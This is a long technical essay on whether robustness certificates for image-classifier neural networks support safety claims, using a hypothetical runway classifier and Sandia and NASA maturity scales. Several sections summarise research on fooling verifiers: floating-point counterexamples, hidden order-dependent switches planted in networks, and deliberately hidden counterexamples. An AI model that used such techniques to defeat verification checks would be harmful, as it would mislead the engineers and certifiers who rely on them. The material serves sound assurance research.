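1. The network gives every image in the region the same label as x₀.
2. That label is correct for x₀.
3. The correct label is the same for every image in the region.
4. Therefore, the network labels every image in the region correctly.

The verifier proves the first premise, and the person who labelled the photograph supplies the second. The third is an assumption about the world that no analysis of the network can establish.

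Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier "astute" around x₀ if it gives every image within ε of x₀ the true label of x₀. Astuteness therefore requires the label to be both stable and correct, and the first two premises together establish it. The program that always answers "clear" is robust everywhere but astute only around images of clear runways. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a reliability model on astuteness and make the same point with a classifier that always answers "dog". They conclude that robustness evidence cannot directly support a claim of reliability unless it concerns the true label.

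In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) extend the argument from one image to a population of images. They prove that accuracy cannot drop below certified accuracy, however an attacker changes the images, as long as every change stays within ε. For the runway network, this lower bound would be about 70%, allowing for sampling error in a test of 1,000 images. The theorem assumes that any two natural images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label does not change within ε of any natural image.

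Yang and colleagues call the first of these r-separation, meaning that images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Two images from different classes therefore can't meet if each moves by less than r. They prove that whenever a population of images is r-separated, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and astute at radius r.

They also measured the separation in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training photographs from different categories differ by 54 brightness steps at some pixel, while researchers typically use an ε of about 8. The narrowest margin was in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the separation was 24 steps for the same ε. They had to exclude three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 to get that figure. The separation in all four collections was well above what the assumption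 requires, which is good evidence that the assumption holds for photographs of this kind.

### An aircraft six pixels in size

A typical CIFAR-10 photograph shows one object that fills much of the frame. On a long approach, an occupied runway may differ from a clear one by only a few pixels. Suppose a small aircraft at the far end of the runway covers three pixels by two and, in the haze, is only two steps brighter than the asphalt.

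Darkening those six pixels by two steps produces exactly the picture that the camera would take of the empty runway. The change is within ε = 2/255. If the verifier has certified the label "occupied" for the original picture, it has also proved that the network will answer "occupied" for the picture of the empty runway, which would be a false alarm.

The opposite case is more dangerous. If the verifier certifies the label "clear" for the picture of the empty runway, the certificate also proves that the network will miss the faint aircraft, because the perturbation set includes the picture with that aircraft.

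If camera noise darkens the six pixels that show the aircraft, the runway is still occupied and "occupied" is still the right answer. But the network receives only the picture, which is now identical to one of an empty runway. It must give identical pictures the same answer, so it will misclassify either the occupied runway or the empty one.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, study this kind of ambiguity, using the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They estimate that it limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49%, not far above the 66.04% the best network in the 2026 competition reached. Yang and colleagues' measurements seem to imply no such limit. The results differ partly because Yang and colleagues take each photograph's label as given, while Zhang and Sun allow for doubt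 about it.

At ε = 2/255, the engineer can probably accept the problem, since a pilot would be unlikely to see so faint an aircraft either. At ε = 16/255, a certificate for "clear" would prove that the network misses an aircraft 16 steps brighter than the runway, and a person might well notice that aircraft.

The straight-line distance used in randomized smoothing causes more trouble with small objects, because it allows large changes to a few pixels. An attacker can erase a six-pixel aircraft that is 40 steps brighter than its surroundings by moving the image only √6 × 40/255 ≈ 0.38. A certificate for "clear" with a radius of 0.58, as in the smoothing example, would therefore prove that the classifier misses even this aircraft, which is much more visible. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note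 that the same difficulty arises in any image collection with small objects.

### Networks that ignore too much

A network certified at too large an ε has to ignore input changes that alter the correct label. Researchers call this excessive invariance, an idea from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). It is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which the network's label changes although the correct label does not.

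Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits from MNIST to test whether changes within ε could make people see a different digit. They used a program to search for such changes to 100 digits, altered 50 digits by hand, and showed the results to 40 people. At ε = 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37 of the program's 100 images and for 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers then tried these images on a network that another team had certified at 87% for the same ε. It gave the original label to 96 of the program's 100 images, as its certificates suggested it would. But it agreed with the human raters on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the handmade images. The proof was mathematically correct, and the network kept its answers even on images where a 3 had become a 5.

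These experiments also show a weakness in r-separation as a test. In MNIST, the closest training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so the collection passes for ε = 0.3, which requires a distance of only 0.6. Yet at that ε, the raters saw a different digit in 21 of the program's 100 images. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the collection, but the third premise also covers altered images outside it. The runway developers could make the same mistake. If their photographs of occupied and clear runways come from different airfields, the pictures will be far apart, but the measurement won't show how little a distant aircraft changes any one of them.

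A smaller ε reduces the risk but may not remove it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that even the standard attack test on CIFAR-10 produces some "invalid data", images that no longer clearly fit their original label, although its human study had only three participants. A better measure of distance cannot fully solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always places images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself. The developers therefore have to justify their perturbation set based on what the camera must be able to detect. For each labelled image where they can justify it, the certificate shows that the network is correct throughout the region.

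### A certificate for a new image

In flight, images have no labels, and they have no certificates unless the aircraft's computer produces one for each frame. A verifier that needs minutes per image is too slow for this, but a method based on a Lipschitz bound may be fast enough.

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to use the network's answer if the received image has a certificate and to abstain otherwise. Mangal and colleagues prove that if an attacker has moved the image by at most ε, and the received image has a certificate at ε, then the attack has not changed the network's answer. The original image lies inside the certified region, so the network must give it the same label.

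For the single-layer classifier, the two-step attack described earlier flips the label but leaves a margin of only −0.92, which certifies less than half a step, so a check at ε = 2/255 would reject the image. The image from the four-step attack would pass the same check with the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who stay within ε, so the disagreement is largely about whether a user can count on attackers staying within it.

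Even when the limit holds, the certificate guarantees only that the network gives the received image the same label as the original. If the network would have mislabelled the original, it mislabels the received image too. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which certifies images that may already contain an attacker's patch, states that its theory covers robustness, not correctness, and assumes that the network labels the unaltered image correctly.

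The engineer can still estimate how often certified answers are right, but only by counting. With the 20 certified mistakes supposed above, the runway network has 720 certificates on its test images, 700 of them for correct answers. If the images in flight resemble the test images and nobody is attacking the system, a certified answer will be right about 97% of the time, compared with 95% for all answers and 89% for those without a certificate.

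## Whether the proof holds for the network that runs

The verifier's 700 proofs concern a mathematical function that computes with real numbers without rounding. The landing aid runs a compiled program on a chip, which rounds almost every result and receives its pictures through other software. Cordeiro and colleagues treat the verified network and the running one as two implementations that may disagree. The engineer's argument therefore needs a premise missing from her first sketch, that the program in the aircraft gives each image the same label as the function in the proof.

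### Rounding errors

Most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, single precision, keeps about seven decimal digits. Even ε = 2/255 has no exact binary form, so a verifier that rounds it down could miss images that differ from the original by exactly two brightness steps.

A standard worst-case bound on the rounding error in a long sum multiplies the number of terms by the largest relative error of one operation (about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision) and by the total size of the terms. For the single-layer classifier with 10,000 weights of size 0.05, this gives at most 10,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 500 = 0.3, so rounding alone can't flip the label of an image with a margin of 3. The actual error would usually be far smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But a certificate only requires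 the smallest margin in the perturbation set to be above zero, and that margin could be 0.0001, which is well below the error bound.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases. They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. For each dataset, they took 32 certified images and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found the allowed perturbation that brought each image closest to being misclassified, and added random changes of about two ten-millionths per pixel to try to flip the label.

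They repeated this for five ways of computing the network, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found a counterexample to a result that MIPVerify had reported as proved. The fastest of the five methods, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

An ordinary certificate's chance of failing is much lower than 82 in 320, because the researchers had searched for images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left a safety margin, although Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from it with a network they had built for the purpose.

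Jia and Rinard argue that verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.0999 guarantees nothing unless somebody has bounded the verifier's own errors. Outward rounding provides such a bound by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that each computed range contains the exact result. For the single-layer classifier, the developers could then require a proven margin above 0.3 instead of above zero. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the errors of the layers before it, so a worst-case allowance may exceed many of the margins.

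### The order of additions

Single-precision arithmetic rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. If a program adds up 512 ones, adds 16,777,216 and then subtracts it again, it gets the correct answer, 512. If the program instead starts from 16,777,216 and adds the ones one at a time, each sum rounds back to 16,777,216, and the final subtraction leaves 0.

A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed together, and can vary between runs.

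Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned sums like this one into hidden switches and added them to a digit classifier, which was 98.11% accurate with the switch off and 0.11% accurate with it on. In two of their five modified networks, the switch depended on the precision of the arithmetic, and in the other three it depended on the order of operations. One of these, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten.

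The researchers then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 test images. All ten detected the easiest order switch, four detected the middle one, and none detected the hardest one or a precision switch. The hardest order switch, however, never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried.

The technique for inserting the switches came from Zombori and colleagues, who in 2021 used a switch to cause numerical errors in a verifier's optimiser. When Szász and colleagues reran that attack, it succeeded against three of the eight configurations they could test. Szász and colleagues' own attacks exploit the difference between the exact network and the running one, so exact arithmetic in the verifier would not stop them. Outward rounding alone would not stop them either, because no step of the sum needs rounding in the first order above, so the computed range contains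 only 512 and excludes the 0 that another order produces.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which covers every output the deployed network might produce. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations can vary. If the order is fixed, interval bounds are practically sound as long as the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. The developers of the landing aid would need evidence that their chip and software always add in the same order, and that the verifier used that order.

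### Quantization after verification

Developers often store weights in fewer bits to save memory and power, a step called quantization. If they do this after verification, the installed network has different weights from the verified one.

Suppose the weights of the single-layer classifier are around 0.05 in size, and the developers round each to the nearest 0.001 so that it fits in 8 bits. No weight changes by more than 0.0005, but over 10,000 pixels these changes could shift the margin by as much as 5, which exceeds a margin of 3. If the rounding errors are random, the typical shift is only about 0.01. Ordinary tests would then probably show the same accuracy as before, but they wouldn't establish whether all the certificates still hold.

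The remedy is to verify the quantized network itself. Whole-number arithmetic makes this easier in one respect because, barring overflow, a sum is the same in any order. Jia and Rinard describe how to get the same benefit from floating-point hardware. If every value passed between layers is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the hardware's error stays below half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer.

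Heavily quantized networks can still be hard to verify, as the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition were.

### Preprocessing

Software between the camera and the network crops, shrinks and adjusts the picture. Suppose the landing aid stretches the contrast of hazy pictures, so that brightness values from 90 to 175 spread over the full range from 0 to 255. This triples every difference in brightness, so a change of one step, the smallest the camera can record, becomes three steps at the network's input. A certificate at ε = 2/255 covers only two steps, so it is correct for the network but covers no change in what the camera recorded. The developers can close this gap by including the contrast adjustment in the model they verify, or by proving how far it can magnify a change.

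Converting the network for the verifier can also alter it. Most verifiers read networks in a file format called ONNX, which Cordeiro and colleagues criticise for lacking a precise mathematical definition. Its documentation explains convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) add that a mistake in how the software pads or arranges an image can yield a valid certificate for the wrong computation. Comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks on many images would catch the larger mistakes, but only a proof that the two networks are equivalent would rule out every mistake.

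### Retraining after the proof

Retraining voids the certificates, and verifying the network again can be slow. At 1,000 seconds per image, the 1,000 test images could take one machine more than 11 days, so the engineer may be tempted to reuse the old certificates. To guard against this, the verifier's report can record a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which the engineer can compare with the fingerprint of the file in the aircraft. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of the verifier NNV can also analyse changes to the weights, which might in principle let one proof cover a small update.

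### False proofs

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their proofs have been wrong. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer set. The results later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an outside solver it relied on. Nobody could tell at first because no other tool had found a counterexample to any of them.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to mislabel particular inputs chosen in advance and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the chosen inputs that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for one of these problems must be wrong.

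Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The researchers traced the errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a library that both tools used. Some networks contain a layer that averages the values in a small window as it slides across the image, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. On one network where this assumption was false, both tools reported proofs for all nine problems with hidden counterexamples. The developers have since fixed the bug, but before then an engineer who ran both tools as a cross-check would have seen them agree on false results.

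*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of such problems that the organisers adopted. In the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding agent. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all the incorrect results are false proofs. A count of zero is only modest evidence of soundness, because the organisers can catch a false proof only if they know the answer or another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports properties as proved based on sampling, and its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound.

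### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. If a verifier finds that the property holds, it can output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check step by step. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this ability to Marabou. Each proof is a tree of cases with a short calculation for each case. According to the paper, checking it mostly involves walking through the tree and adding up multiples of known constraints.

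Branch and bound split the small ReLU network into two cases earlier, so the written proof would give one calculation for each. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, for example, y = 2x₂, so the checker multiplies the known limit x₂ ≥ 0.05 by 2 to get y ≥ 0.1. It also confirms that the cases cover every input. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions so that the checker does not round.

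The checker needs to be trustworthy too. Marabou's first checker was an ordinary C++ program, which raised the same doubts about rounding and bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that the new checker is correct.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations to produce proofs, and that the proofs take up a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average.

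Work in 2026 has moved towards more checking inside theorem provers. George and colleagues define networks in the theorem prover Lean and check the output of outside verifiers there. For a very simple single-layer digit classifier, they certified 318 of 360 test images, at about 0.03 milliseconds per check. On 30 competition-style problems with a larger network, the methods they ran in Lean proved 6, while an unchecked verifier proved 13. Those 6 proofs still relied on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's core cannot reason about. In a separate experiment, one step took 1,212 seconds with arithmetic that Lean defines precisely, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. The proof also does not cover code for graphics processors.

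*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects network verifiers to several theorem provers but leaves importing checked proofs to future work. The competition does not yet require proofs for positive results, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

### A certifier with a proof of its own

Another approach is to prove once that the certifying program is correct, instead of checking a new proof for every image. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, after finding serious flaws in a Lipschitz-based certifier by Leino and colleagues.

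To exploit one of the flaws, the researchers took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This left the network's answers unchanged but made the certifier's estimate of the Lipschitz constant far too small. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ₂ distance of 1.58, yet they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

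They wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. Like the older certifier, it multiplies the bounds for each layer into a Lipschitz bound L. It certifies an output if the winning label leads every other label by more than ε × L. The older certifier approaches each layer's bound from below, so stopping early makes the bound too small. The new one approaches it from above, so stopping early can only reduce the number of outputs it certifies.

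The Dafny proof shows that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within ε of the original gets a different label. It covers the actual code, which calculates with exact fractions. But it assumes some standard mathematical facts, including two about the sizes of matrices, and users also have to trust Dafny. Most importantly for the landing aid, the specification describes a network that calculates with real numbers, so the certifier treats the scores it receives from a floating-point network as exact.

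It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, which excludes the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Tobler and colleagues report these results:

| Images | Hidden neurons | ε (ℓ₂) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
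| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Each output then takes about 8 milliseconds, fast enough to certify ten frames a second in flight. The verified code lowers certified accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points compared with the older certifier on the same networks. The restriction to simple networks lowers it much more. On CIFAR-10, the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite at the same ε is 78.1%.

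### Are the errors too small to matter?

A developer might object that this is excessive, since rounding errors are often around a millionth, while a typical margin might be 1 or more. Jia and Rinard had to search for images at the edge of what their verifier could prove, and Szász and colleagues had to tamper with their networks, so neither experiment shows an ordinary certificate failing on an ordinary photograph.

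This point is reasonable for rounding but weaker for the other gaps. Marabou's false proofs in 2023 appeared in a normal competition, and a contrast adjustment can triple every change without anyone intending harm.

The engineer can collect evidence on how often rounding errors matter by running the test images on the aircraft's computer, measuring how far the scores differ from a high-precision calculation, and comparing the differences with the margins that the verifier proved. Suppose the worst-case rounding error for the runway network is 0.1, and 640 of the 700 certificates have a proven margin above that. She can use those 640 without assuming anything about typical rounding errors. To use the other 60 as well, she has to assume that the actual errors are smaller than their margins, and cite her measurements in support.

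If an engineer leaves rounding out of her assurance argument, she is still assuming that it never changes a certified label, but she hasn't told the certifying authority. Her measurements also won't rule out a backdoor that isn't triggered during the tests, so if the weights came from an outside supplier, she has to state in the argument why she trusts them.

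## What a maturity scale records about a certificate

The runway classifier earned level 4 on an invented scale, but engineers have used similar scales for years to grade computer simulations. Sandia National Laboratories and NASA have each published a detailed one. Neither scale was designed for image classifiers, so placing the 700 certificates on either takes some interpretation.

### Sandia's six elements

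Sandia does engineering for US nuclear weapons, and it relies on simulations to predict how systems behave in conditions that nobody can test. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposed a way to grade such simulations. An assessor gives each of six elements of the work a level from 0 to 3.

At level 0, the team has relied on its own judgment. At level 1, it has assessed the element informally. At level 2, the assessment is partly formal and has had some peer review. Level 3 requires a formal assessment that independent reviewers have examined. "Formal" here means that the team followed a set procedure, not that anyone proved a theorem. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and the assessor can give fractional scores, such as 1.5 for a team that meets half the requirements for level 2.

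These levels measure the work behind a prediction, not its accuracy. Oberkampf and colleagues give the example of a team that at first ignores uncertainty, then runs several simulations and finds that variation in the strength of a component's welds has a large effect. Its uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1. The prediction is no more accurate than before, but anyone who relies on it now knows about the welds. In early trials of the scale, users commonly took a higher score to mean better accuracy.

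The scale also deliberately leaves out whether a simulation is good enough for its purpose. Its designers have found that accuracy requirements keep changing with budgets, schedules and the decision maker's attitude to risk, so they want the assessor to grade the work first and compare it with the requirements afterwards. They add that a model can be accurate while the system it describes is unsafe.

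The table shows one reasonable way to place the evidence for the runway classifier:

| Element | What the assessor examines | Nearest evidence for the runway classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much detail of the real object the model leaves out | Image resolution |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Whether the model rests on physical laws or on fits to data | None, since the network is a fit to data |
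| Code verification | Errors in the algorithms and software | Comparison of the aircraft's program with the network that the verifier analysed |
| Solution verification | Numerical errors and analysts' mistakes | Bound on rounding errors |
| Model validation | How carefully the team compared predictions with measurements | Test on 1,000 labelled images |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | How uncertain inputs affect the output | The 700 certificates |

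Code verification concerns whether the software carries out the mathematics correctly. The 700 proofs assume that it does, so they don't belong under code verification, even though they are called formal verification. Validation requires a comparison with the real world. The developers made one when they checked the network's labels against those that people had given the test images, but the proofs add no new measurements.

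That leaves uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis, where a certificate belongs because it shows how one kind of uncertainty affects the output. The label stays the same even if every pixel is off by up to two brightness steps.

On the certificates alone, though, the classifier might get only 1 or 1.5, in the lower half of the scale. Higher scores require broader evidence than this mathematical proof provides. At level 2, a team has to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. A range of two steps in either direction does not separate a camera's random noise from a fixed calibration error that nobody has measured. Level 2 also requires a quantitative sensitivity analysis for most of the model's parameters, and an assessor could reasonably say that haze and sun angle matter as much to a landing as pixel noise does.

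Oberkampf and colleagues also cap the levels for validation and uncertainty quantification at two above the lower of code verification and solution verification. If the developers of the landing aid have never examined rounding errors, their solution verification is at level 0, and no number of certificates can raise uncertainty quantification above level 2. The rule is sensible for certificates because a proof about the exact network is worth less if nobody knows how closely the running program follows it.

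Certificates do not affect the score for the physics element. A "fully empirical" model, meaning a statistical fit to data, gets level 0, and this includes ordinary neural networks.

### NASA's two assessments

NASA developed its scale in response to a review that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has levels from 0 to 4 and two assessments. The capability assessment covers how a team developed a model, with factors for data, verification, validation, technical review and management. The results assessment covers a particular use of the model, with factors for the model's fit to that use, input data, uncertainty, "results robustness", technical review and management. Unlike Sandia, NASA does not let assessors give partial credit.

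A runway classifier is a borderline case for this standard. In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) recommends applying the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond, and expects it to be less applicable to others. The classifier reports what is on a runway, which is not quite a prediction of a response. Still, trying to place its certificates on the maturity scale shows how much their placement depends on wording.

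According to the NASA handbook, a model is verified if it meets its specifications and the team has found all significant numerical errors and kept them within set limits. If the developers specify that labels must stay the same when each pixel changes by up to 2/255, the 700 certificates become evidence of verification, although they belonged under uncertainty on Sandia's scale.

The certificates would not earn a high level by themselves. From level 2 upwards, the team must have evaluated all of the model's components, features and couplings. At level 3, the team must also have evaluated the model end to end, which for the landing aid would include the software that crops and adjusts each picture. Level 3 also requires all important errors to satisfy the project's requirements, so the 90 images for which the verifier found counterexamples could count against the network. The handbook adds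 that verification does not ensure that a model matches the real system or addresses the problem of interest.

If the specification does not mention stability, the certificates fit better under uncertainty, where the ranking is odd. NASA gives interval analysis as an example of how to estimate the effect of uncertain inputs at level 2. Its example for level 3 is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the model on many randomly drawn inputs. Interval bounds are the simplest way to compute a certificate, so an assessor could place the 700 proofs at level 2 and a large test with random noise at level 3, if the test covered all known sources of uncertainty.

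But a team can test with random noise for years without finding the worst combination of changes, as the single-layer classifier showed. Interval bounds cover that combination from the start.

The ranking makes more sense for NASA's usual work. An engineer who simulates a spacecraft wants to know how widely the results are likely to vary, and nobody is choosing the errors to do the most damage. The methods are only examples, so an assessor has some freedom. But a developer who took them literally could raise the level by replacing a proof with random tests.

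The results assessment requires a warning that would be useful for certificates. A team that uses a model outside the limits within which it was verified and validated has to state with its results which limit it exceeded and by how much. If developers tested a landing aid only in daylight, its results at night would carry this warning. The invented level 4 doesn't require such a warning.

### What NASA means by robustness

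NASA's "results robustness" factor grades how thoroughly a team knows the sensitivities of its results, meaning how much the results change when a variable or parameter changes. This is a different property from the one in a robustness certificate. At level 2, the team knows the sensitivity for a few variables and parameters, and NASA suggests that "a few" should mean fewer than 20%. At level 3 it knows between 20% and 50%, and at level 4 more than half, including most or all of those with the largest effect.

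A fragile model can therefore score well. Suppose the developers find, for every test image, exactly which pixels affect the label most and the smallest change that flips it, and this change is always less than one brightness step. The network's certified accuracy at 2/255 would be zero, but the developers could claim a high level for results robustness because they know its sensitivities very well.

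A network with many certificates might score lower, because a certificate bounds the combined effect of all 10,000 pixels without showing which ones matter most. The developers may also never have studied how the label depends on haze or distance.

The two notions also have different ideals. In the NASA handbook, the ideal model has the same sensitivities as the real system. When a small aircraft appears at the far end of a runway, the runway changes from clear to occupied, so the classifier's label should change even if only six pixels do. A network that ignores those pixels is less sensitive than it should be, but the same insensitivity would count as a success under a certificate with a large enough ε.

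A level 4 score for results robustness in a NASA assessment is therefore not evidence that small disturbances leave the output unchanged.

### Adapting the scales to neural networks

Sandia has begun to adapt its six elements to machine learning. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, replaces geometric fidelity with data representation, because a machine-learning model can be no more credible than its training data. Acquesta also broadens the physics element to cover knowledge of the subject area and adds an element for explainability. Validation and uncertainty quantification carry over most easily.

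Code verification and solution verification merge into a single element, "code/solution evaluation", which Acquesta describes as one of the hardest to define. In a conventional simulation, verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. For example, a team simulating heat flow can run the program on a simple case with a known solution and measure the error. Machine-learning models "do not start with equations", so they have no known solution to compare with.

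The mathematics of neural networks offers only limited help. The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Acquesta points out that this is not sufficient in practice. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find good weights, and training can get stuck at weights that are better than any nearby alternative but far from the best.

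Certificates could fill a small part of this gap. Local robustness is an exact requirement that a verifier can check without an equation for what makes a runway occupied. But it only concerns the network's behaviour near chosen images. Acquesta's slides do not mention local robustness. Her examples come from scientific machine learning, such as using a network to correct an epidemic model's errors, so the new elements may need more work before they suit a camera-based classifier.

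NASA has not changed its factors for AI, but its handbook recommends additional evidence. The team should show that it had enough training data to fit every parameter with the necessary confidence, that the data include abnormal conditions, and that it looked for coincidental patterns. Training data can also be "too clean", which leaves a model unable to cope with noisy inputs. To support verification, the team should also show that the network is a suitable size, because it can't match the real system if it is too simple and may learn coincidences if it is too complex.

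For the landing aid, the developers might have to show that the training pictures of occupied and clear runways come from the same airfields. Otherwise the network could learn to recognise the airfield instead of the aircraft. The 700 certificates would not expose this mistake, since a label that depends on the airfield can still be stable. The handbook's discussion of AI models does not mention formal proofs or certificates.

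### Does any scale name formal verification?

Neither Sandia's scale nor NASA's has a level that requires formal verification. At Sandia this seems to be a matter of principle. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), who drafted levels for the new explainability element in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, explain that the original scale measures whether a team has done something that meets a requirement, not whether it used a specific method.

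Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, introduced a "certification readiness matrix" after a workshop that the German information security office organised with the TÜV association of inspection bodies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. The matrix combines phases of an AI system's life with properties such as safety and robustness, and gives each combination a score from 0 to 10 for how far auditors can examine that property, not how well a particular network performs. Berghoff and colleagues set the first scores by intuition and had not yet worked out what each score should require, so the 2022 matrix did not tie any score to formal verification.

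A paper about bias proposes a broader ranking of evidence. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, order ways of verifying AI systems by rigour, from checks of basic metrics to continuous monitoring of systems in use. They also separate internal validity, which concerns how a system works, from external validity, which concerns how reliable it is where people use it. The 700 certificates would be internal evidence. No improvement in the proofs would turn them into external evidence, for which the team needs data from actual landings. (Outside machine learning, the Common Criteria for security products reserve their highest level for formally verified designs.)

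A scale for mathematical proofs shows how a maturity scheme could treat certificates more carefully. *ProofVMM* (2026) grades proofs written for the theorem prover Lean from level 0 to level 4, and rejects a simple division into "verified" and "unverified". A proof that Lean has checked completely, with no gaps or added assumptions, can reach level 3. Level 4 always requires human judgement. A proof's level also depends on whether its formal statement faithfully expresses the claim its author meant to prove.

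For a certificate, the corresponding judgement is whether "no pixel changes by more than 2/255" describes the disturbances that matter to a landing aid. *ProofVMM* also grades each claim separately rather than the project as a whole, and a proof usually cannot rank higher than the weakest result it depends on. On such a scale, developers who gave the network a high level for its 700 certified images would also have to record the other 300.

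### The case for awarding a level

A company could still decide that a level for formal verification is useful. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A level lets a manager compare models that different teams built.
2. Teams that want the level will do the analysis it requires.
3. The level records how rigorously they did it.
4. The company can require higher levels where a failure would do more harm.
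5. The company should therefore award a level for robustness certificates.

This is a reason to keep such a record, but it does not settle whether a safety argument can use the maturity level as a premise.

### Comparing two networks

Suppose network A has certificates at ε = 1/255 for 90% of a set of images its developers chose. Network B has certificates at ε = 8/255 for 60% of a random sample of images from real landings. Both teams can truthfully report that they formally verified robustness, so both networks reach level 4 on the invented scale.

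A certificate at 8/255 also holds at 1/255, because the larger region contains the smaller one. Network B therefore has certificates at 1/255 for between 60% and 100% of the sample from real landings. Network A's figure for real landings depends on how its developers chose their images. If only 40% of real landings resemble the chosen images, and the 90% carries over to those landings, that accounts for 36% of all landings. The developers have no evidence about the remaining 60%, so the total could be anything from 36% to 96%. Either network might be more robust at 1/255.

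B's larger ε has two drawbacks. B's certificates for "clear" also cover pictures of faint aircraft, which B will therefore miss, and certified networks tend to make more ordinary mistakes at a larger ε. The engineer might prefer A if the camera's noise never exceeds one step and A's certificates hold up on a random sample.

The company could write a minimum into the level's definition, such as certificates at 2/255 for 60% of a random sample from actual use. This would distinguish the two networks and is clearly better than "formally verified" alone, but it works only for models of the same kind. A change of two brightness steps doesn't apply to a network that sorts sentences, so a manager with forty different models would need many different minimums, and equal levels would no longer represent comparable results.

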